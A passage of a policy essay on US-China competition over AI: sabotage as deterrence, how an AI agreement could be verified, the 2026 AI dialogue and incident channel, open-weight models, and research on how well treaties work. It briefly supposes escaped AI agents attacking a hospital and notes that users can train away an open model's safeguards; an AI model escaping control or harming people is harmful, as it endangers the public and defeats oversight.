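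*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also questions how much a country would gain by winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others completely, and argue that cooperation, perhaps backed by careful deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk. In the example at the start of this section, lowering the value of winning from 100 to 60 makes joint restraint better than racing alone once *p* is above about 8 per cent.

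Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who believe in a sudden, decisive advantage. They acknowledge that most American policy in 2024 aimed at a general technological lead instead. A government that expects AI to strengthen its economy and army gradually has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack, and may reasonably keep pursuing that lead. It could then end up in the dangerous kind of race without having decided to enter one.

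### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent that requires no agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival nearing AI dominance, so each state should expect its own attempt to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply and finally missile strikes. They want governments to tell one another in advance how they would respond, and to build large data centres far from cities.

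The idea is attractive because it doesn't require countries to trust each other or let inspectors in. The threat is also believable, since large data centres are hard to hide and depend on outside electricity. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges.

But Iran replaced the centrifuges fairly quickly. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Sabotage may only delay a programme, and the victim learns to hide its next attempt. Destroying the data centre where an AI model was trained also may not destroy the model, because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied elsewhere.

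Detection is a bigger problem. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government can't easily tell whether a rival is about to achieve AI dominance or is just training next year's commercial product. Suppose being dominated would mean a loss of 200 units, while a strike would bring retaliation that causes a loss of 30 and would stop the project half the time. Striking is worthwhile if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the project is about to succeed. If governments struck when the chance was just above 30 per cent, nearly seven in ten strikes would target projects that were not about to succeed.

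The victim would then have to decide what the attack meant. Data centres also serve banks and hospitals, so a strike intended as a limited warning could look like the start of a war. If the victim protects its data centres with missile defences or moves them underground, its rival may conclude that a bid for dominance has begun, as in Jervis's security dilemma. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would prevent war, whereas Katzke and Futerman see much the same threat as a reason to expect it. The threat probably makes an open bid for dominance less attractive, but it would work much better if each side could reliably check what the other was doing.

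### What the two governments say

In September 2025 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump has also resisted some limits at home. When he agreed to an alert system with Xi Jinping a year later, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

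Bessent took a slightly different line in September, telling the American broadcaster CNBC that OpenAI's management, rather than "a swarm of agents", was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and that AI developers could slow down whenever they liked (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). But an American company that slows down alone may lose ground to China, the outcome his government most wants to avoid.

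China officially favours global rules made at the United Nations. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel", and that China would also keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The year before, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

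A government can support rules on AI without supporting a slowdown. Earlier that September, China's foreign ministry rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against spreading panic, according to an Axios report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha. China is behind, so a pause that froze both countries' progress would leave it in second place. It would have less reason to object to a limit set above its current capabilities. In November, an editorial in the state-run China Daily complained that Washington promotes cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

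Both governments therefore say that AI is dangerous enough to justify discussion but not a slowdown. If these statements reflect what they believe, they are in one of the first two games. But public statements are poor evidence of private beliefs, because a government that wanted a good deal would not reveal how much it feared having no deal.

### How could anybody check?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the strongest models are commercial products and the same data centres can train them and run them for customers. Biological laboratories pose the same problem for verification. AI is easier to verify in one respect, because the most capable models need enormous numbers of specialised chips.

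| Method | What it could show | What it could miss | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power each side has | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and more efficient methods | Sellers keep records, but there is no shared register |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether declared sites hold the declared chips | Hidden sites, and what the chips are computing | Satellites can find large sites now, but inspectors would need a treaty |
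| Reports from the hardware | Where a chip is, and perhaps what kind of work it is doing | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Location checks exist, but reports on the work are still research |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Anything known only to loyal or frightened staff | Some legal protection in the United States, very little for a Chinese citizen who informs foreigners |

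**Counting chips** would be easiest where they are made, since very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, a range far too wide for a treaty. If a country had two million chips and inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, 100,000 would be missing. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, the missing chips could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about six days, and complete a run fifty times larger in less than ten months. A 5 per cent gap in the count could therefore leave room for a serious secret project, even though the same gap in a count of missiles would hardly change the nuclear balance.

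Data centres are easier to find. If each of those 100,000 chips needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a site that holds them all uses 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling equipment that such a site needs. A cheat could spread the chips over many smaller sites, but this would slow down some kinds of training and involve more people who might reveal the violation.

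An inspector in a data centre would still not know what the chips were doing. Training a model by reinforcement learning looks much like running it for users, because the chips spend much of their time generating text in both cases. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests a way to check training. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. This would require secure chips that both governments trusted, and most chips already in use were not built for it.

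Checking roughly where a chip is located is relatively easy. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025, but China is unlikely to accept American reporting software in its data centres. China's internet regulator had already summoned the company that July to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking features or "backdoors". The United States would have the same objection to Chinese software.

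Insiders can reveal what technical monitoring can't, such as the purpose of a project, but they are an unreliable way to detect violations. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, had operated for about 15 years before its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. Whistleblowers would also expose violations more often in the United States, because it is more open, so China might appear more compliant than it was.

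Methods of detecting a secret AI project work better in combination. Such a project would have to obtain chips without leaving a trace in the records, power them without attracting attention, and keep hundreds of engineers quiet. If each of three independent methods had a 40 per cent chance of exposing the project within a year, together they would have about a 78 per cent chance.

### How fast is fast enough?

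Verification can only stabilise an agreement if the warning leaves time to respond. Suppose one side needs twelve months of secret work to gain an irreversible lead, while the other needs six months to detect the cheating and three to restart its own programme. The agreement survives with three months to spare. If AI then doubles the speed of AI research, the cheating side needs only six months. Detection still takes six, so the cheating side gains its lead before the other can restart its programme.

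Slow detection can undermine an agreement even before anyone cheats. A government that expects to learn of a violation within weeks can risk stopping its own work, but if it expects to wait a year, it may keep a secret project as insurance. Its rival has the same reason to do so.

Faster alarms also mean more false ones. If inspectors monitor 200 data centres and each centre has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm each month, they can expect two false alarms a month. An agreement that ended at the first alarm would be unlikely to survive its first month. The parties need a quick way to investigate, such as a visit within days. They also need a response that starts small and a contact on the other side who will answer the telephone.

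### The talks of 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed on such a telephone line in September 2026. Their officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, mainly to discuss trade. According to China's Commerce Ministry, the two sides set up an AI dialogue led by Bessent and He, held its first round, and agreed to hold the next by the end of November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

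Trump and Xi endorsed the plan during Xi's state visit that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers to artificial intelligence throughout, while the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even between governments that agree on little else. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and an early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. Both sides want to avoid a war by mistake, so this part of the problem is close to an assurance game. But either government might be tempted to say nothing, because a warning would be embarrassing and might reveal what its country's models can do. In 1986 the Soviet Union didn't announce the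 Chernobyl accident until instruments at a Swedish power station had picked up the radiation, and an escaped AI may be harder to trace than radiation.

Much of the channel is still undefined. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the talks on the Chinese side, who expected the November round to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents countries must report and how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Staffing matters because one side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry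 declined a call from the American defence secretary.

In mid-November the two governments were cooperating and competing at once. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese companies had rented computing power on chips they weren't allowed to buy. Three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid friction over the chips.

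Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding goes further than a statement by Xi and Joe Biden in November 2024, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

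Nobody could easily verify a promise to make weapons wait for human approval, because removing that requirement may take only a software change. That matters less in peacetime, when each government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons. In a war, the side whose weapons didn't wait would react faster, so the two countries would face a prisoner's dilemma when they most needed the promise to hold.

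It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet again in Shenzhen, and the leaders' summit there may have served as that meeting. The two governments held a video conference on trade on 13 November, but Xinhua's account mentions only tariffs and farm goods, not AI. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for that month. Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had happened.

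Even if it did happen, nothing made public so far limits what either country may build. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, negotiators can trade concessions across issues, such as access to chips in return for inspections, but disputes about soybeans and tariffs could also disrupt it. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

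### Models that nobody can recall

Until the two governments agree on a limit, the United States could impose one on its own companies, but Chinese open-weight models would reduce its effect. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model and alter it. Users can train away its safeguards, and the developer can't switch it off or recall it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of the strongest open-weight models.

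Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and stop completely. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they catch up in nine months. If they slow to half speed because they have no new American models to learn from, they take 18 months. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. Amodei's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lead gives a range of 12 to 24 months at half speed. An American pause could therefore provide a useful but limited amount of time.

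The same time limit applies to dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software. When an American company withholds a model that is too good at this, as Anthropic did with Mythos, defenders gain time to repair their systems, but only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. Any criminal with enough computing power can then run that model.

Open weights make a holdout more damaging to an AI agreement than one was to the ozone treaty. A country that made 5 per cent of the world's CFCs could do about 5 per cent of the damage, but anyone in the world can copy a dangerous model once one country publishes it. A single holdout can therefore undo what all the others have agreed. Chip controls help a little, because running a large model for millions of users takes many chips, but they don't stop a small group from running a few copies.

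China has its own reasons to want a limit on publishing AI models. A published model that can break into hospital computer systems would work as well against Chinese hospitals as American ones, and the Chinese government has always been wary of technology that its citizens can use without supervision. Bessent said in September that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. But a limit on publishing would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, which keep most of their best models closed, and China could suspect that the United States intended this. The United States might have to offer something in return, perhaps by applying the same limit to the testing and sale of closed models.

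A limit on publishing models would need no inspectors, because either government could download a published model and test it. They would detect a violation almost immediately, but too late to stop the model from spreading, because other people would already have copies.

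## How well treaties work on average, and what enforcement adds

Any AI agreement between the United States and China will join more than 250,000 existing treaties. People can argue that treaties work by citing the Montreal Protocol, or that they don't by citing the Biological Weapons Convention. Comparing many treaties leaves less room to choose examples that suit a thesis, though such comparisons have their own problems.

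### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the largest comparison of how well treaties work, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They collected 224 statistical studies of treaties' effects and pooled the 82 better ones. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only the trade and finance treaties measurably achieved their aims.

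The original studies measured very different outcomes, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of its random error). A value above about 2 means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. A higher Z-statistic does not necessarily mean a larger effect, because it also depends on how precisely the effect was measured. A treaty that raised trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, would score 4, while one that reduced torture by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 10, would score only 1. Governments publish trade figures and hide torture, so trade treaties may have scored higher partly because researchers had better data.

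Some treaties were even associated with harm. Child labour increased under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

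Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, seemed to work better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed comparisons by field, enforcement and number of parties, so the team did not choose them after seeing the results.

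The finding on transparency is surprising because satellites and inspectors seemed to do much of what an enforcer would do for the nuclear treaties. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, a paper on drug-resistant infections, offers a possible explanation. Trade agreements exchange concessions, so a country harmed by a breach can withdraw a concession of its own. A government that tortures its citizens takes nothing from the other members of a human rights treaty, and they would gain nothing by torturing their own citizens in response. In disarmament, every member has a stake in whether the others comply. Transparency should therefore help most where it lets other countries protect themselves, and an average across five fields could easily hide that effect.

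Newer work supports the result for trade. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found no clear sign that membership of GATT or its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), increased trade, and later studies had conflicting results. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, by Campos, Larch and colleagues, pooled 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found a positive average effect. It found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, perhaps because Rose's finding had made either result worth publishing.

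### Why states mostly comply

Most states seem to keep most of their treaties, even though few treaties punish violations. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) recommend starting from the assumption that states generally mean to comply, though they admit that nobody can prove this assumption. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

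Chayes and Chayes base the assumption mostly on how governments work. Officials can't constantly reconsider every policy, so they follow existing rules by default. Years of negotiation also let a government shape a treaty to its interests, and sometimes change what it thinks those interests are. Once it has signed, breaking the treaty has worse consequences than the same act would have had before. If the Soviet Union had built missile defences without any treaty against them, Chayes and Chayes expect that the United States would have made a limited military or political response. Building them in violation of the ABM Treaty would have endangered cooperation on everything else. The United States responded more mildly than that to the forbidden Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, though it did hold up START.

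On this view, states usually break treaties because the rules are unclear, because they lack the means to comply, or because of social and economic changes they can't control. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and seldom used. Russia's late phase-out of CFCs partly fits this account, since foreign donors paid to close its factories, but the treaty's other members also restricted its exports.

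The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe and North America, fits much less well. Its requirements were clear and undisputed. Countries had enough time to meet their targets, and those with more political capacity were no more likely to comply.

States can also comply with a treaty without solving the problem it was meant to solve. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

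Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, base their criticism on this difference. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, and finds about the same number. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments avoid negotiating treaties they expect members to break. Downs and his co-authors therefore want to know a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

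Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, as a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff illustrates. If the countries agree to cut their tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of suspending the deal for two rounds is enough to deter cheating. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. At a cut of about 37 per cent, only the threat of permanent cancellation is enough, and nothing deters cheating on a deeper cut. The other country's retaliation is enough punishment if it hurts the cheat more than the cheating helped.

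The history of arms control partly supports this argument. According to Downs and colleagues, SALT II would have let the superpowers increase their land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent and their total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, so it hardly needed enforcing. INF and START made real cuts without formal penalties, but Downs and colleagues doubt that these were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that had planned the larger forces was disappearing. That objection is stronger for START, signed in 1991, than for INF, signed in 1987.

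Under GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments took on more demanding trade obligations in the 1990s, they also created the WTO, where retaliation was authorised unless every member opposed it.

Downs and his co-authors also found violations that unclear rules or a lack of resources could not explain. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five great powers. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent larger than announced, an excess unlikely to result from misreading the treaty. Unclear rules did play some part. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons, which the United States justified under an allowance for protection against air and submarine attack. The Americans missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic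 politics discouraged them from responding to those they knew about.

Rules for oil tankers are a more hopeful case. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Scholars in the school of Chayes and Chayes cite this as a success for transparency. Downs and his co-authors reply that the inspections worked because they could lead to detention.

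Governments write few penalties into treaties, which is odd if penalties help so much. Downs and his co-authors think that leaders negotiating trade treaties expect a powerful industry to demand protection one day, and expect that they will want to give in, so they choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept when necessary. If that is right, governments often make enforcement weak on purpose.

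### Who signs, and when

Even a demanding treaty may look more effective than it is, because the countries that join differ from those that stay out. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which commits countries that accept it not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

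The 50-point difference can't all be credited to the promise, because much of the improvement came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signing, from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. The Fund generally encouraged countries to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

Von Stein compares treaties to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, the drug may appear to cause the disease. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign countries to treaties that way. She used a statistical model that allows for hidden causes of both signing and good behaviour, such as a government's commitment to free markets, and concluded that signing itself had little effect on behaviour.

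Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, object that her model depends on strong assumptions about those hidden causes. They also point out that a treaty can attract countries that already mean to comply and still make them comply more. A government that removed restrictions before signing might not have kept them off for twenty years without the promise. The evidence on Article VIII is good enough to reject the 50-point difference as a measure of the treaty's effect, but I doubt it can settle whether the true effect is zero.

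Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. If countries sign arms agreements mainly when a rivalry is dangerous, the signatories may still arm faster than countries that never needed a treaty. Selection may also partly explain the finding that enforcement works, because governments that accept penalties are probably the ones that expect to comply. A penalty clause could then help identify which governments intend to comply, even if no penalty is ever imposed.

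### Why a lasting agreement can take so long

Fearon argues that governments negotiate seriously only over agreements they think they can enforce. If so, selection also happens at an earlier stage, before serious negotiation begins. This may be why historians of treaty negotiations find that governments argued a lot over terms but showed little fear of cheating. His model gives a rough idea of how long patient states might hold out for better terms.

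Suppose two states would each gain 6 a year from an agreement on their own preferred terms and 5 a year on their rival's. If they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, the extra 1 a year is worth 10 today. A state that holds out for another year gives up the 5 it could have had by accepting its rival's terms. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the rival gives in at a rate of about one chance in two per year, since half of 10 is 5. When both sides give in at that rate, the average wait is one year. If they discount the future at only 2 per cent, the extra 1 a year is worth 50, so each side will keep waiting even if its rival gives in at a rate of one chance in ten per year. The average wait then rises to five years.

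| How much better the preferred terms are | Average wait at a 10% discount rate | Average wait at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% better (6 a year instead of 5) | 1 year | 5 years |
| Twice as good (2 a year instead of 1) | 5 years | 25 years |

These are the longest average waits the model allows. In other versions of the contest, one side may give in at once. Fearon also assumes that only two deals are possible. If the states can compromise between the two, bargaining theory gives no clear prediction, though long delays can still happen when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal. A state that can do without a deal shows this more convincingly by waiting than by saying so.

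The model also supports temporary agreements, like the five-year SALT freeze of 1972, because states have less to gain by holding out for better terms. But members of a short agreement also have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

### How much carries over to great powers

Only five of the UN's 193 members are permanent members of the Security Council, so a study that counts every country equally will mostly describe the other 188. Hoffman's team also left out treaties between only two countries, such as SALT, INF, START and New START. Its finding that security treaties work poorly is therefore weak evidence about the agreements most like a bargain between the United States and China.

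More encouragingly, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better, possibly because large groups weaken the terms until everyone can accept them. Two or three great powers would make a very small forum. But the successful forums included the OECD, whose members are mostly friendly democracies, and rivals may not benefit as much from negotiating in a small group.

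The finding on enforcement is the hardest to apply to great powers. Expulsion is a poor threat against a great power if the treaty mainly restrains it, because expulsion would lift those restraints. Even the WTO has struggled with its largest members. In 2007 its arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against US restrictions on online gambling, up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions. The United States later blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear new cases. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing it.

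Great powers can still punish one another directly. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, which pools 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018, finds that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the countries had traded heavily beforehand. The United States therefore has more economic leverage over China than it had over the Soviet Union, but China has leverage too, as its restrictions on rare earths showed in 2025. Studies of sanctions may also underestimate how well punishment works, because when a threat succeeds, the sanction is often never imposed and so isn't counted.
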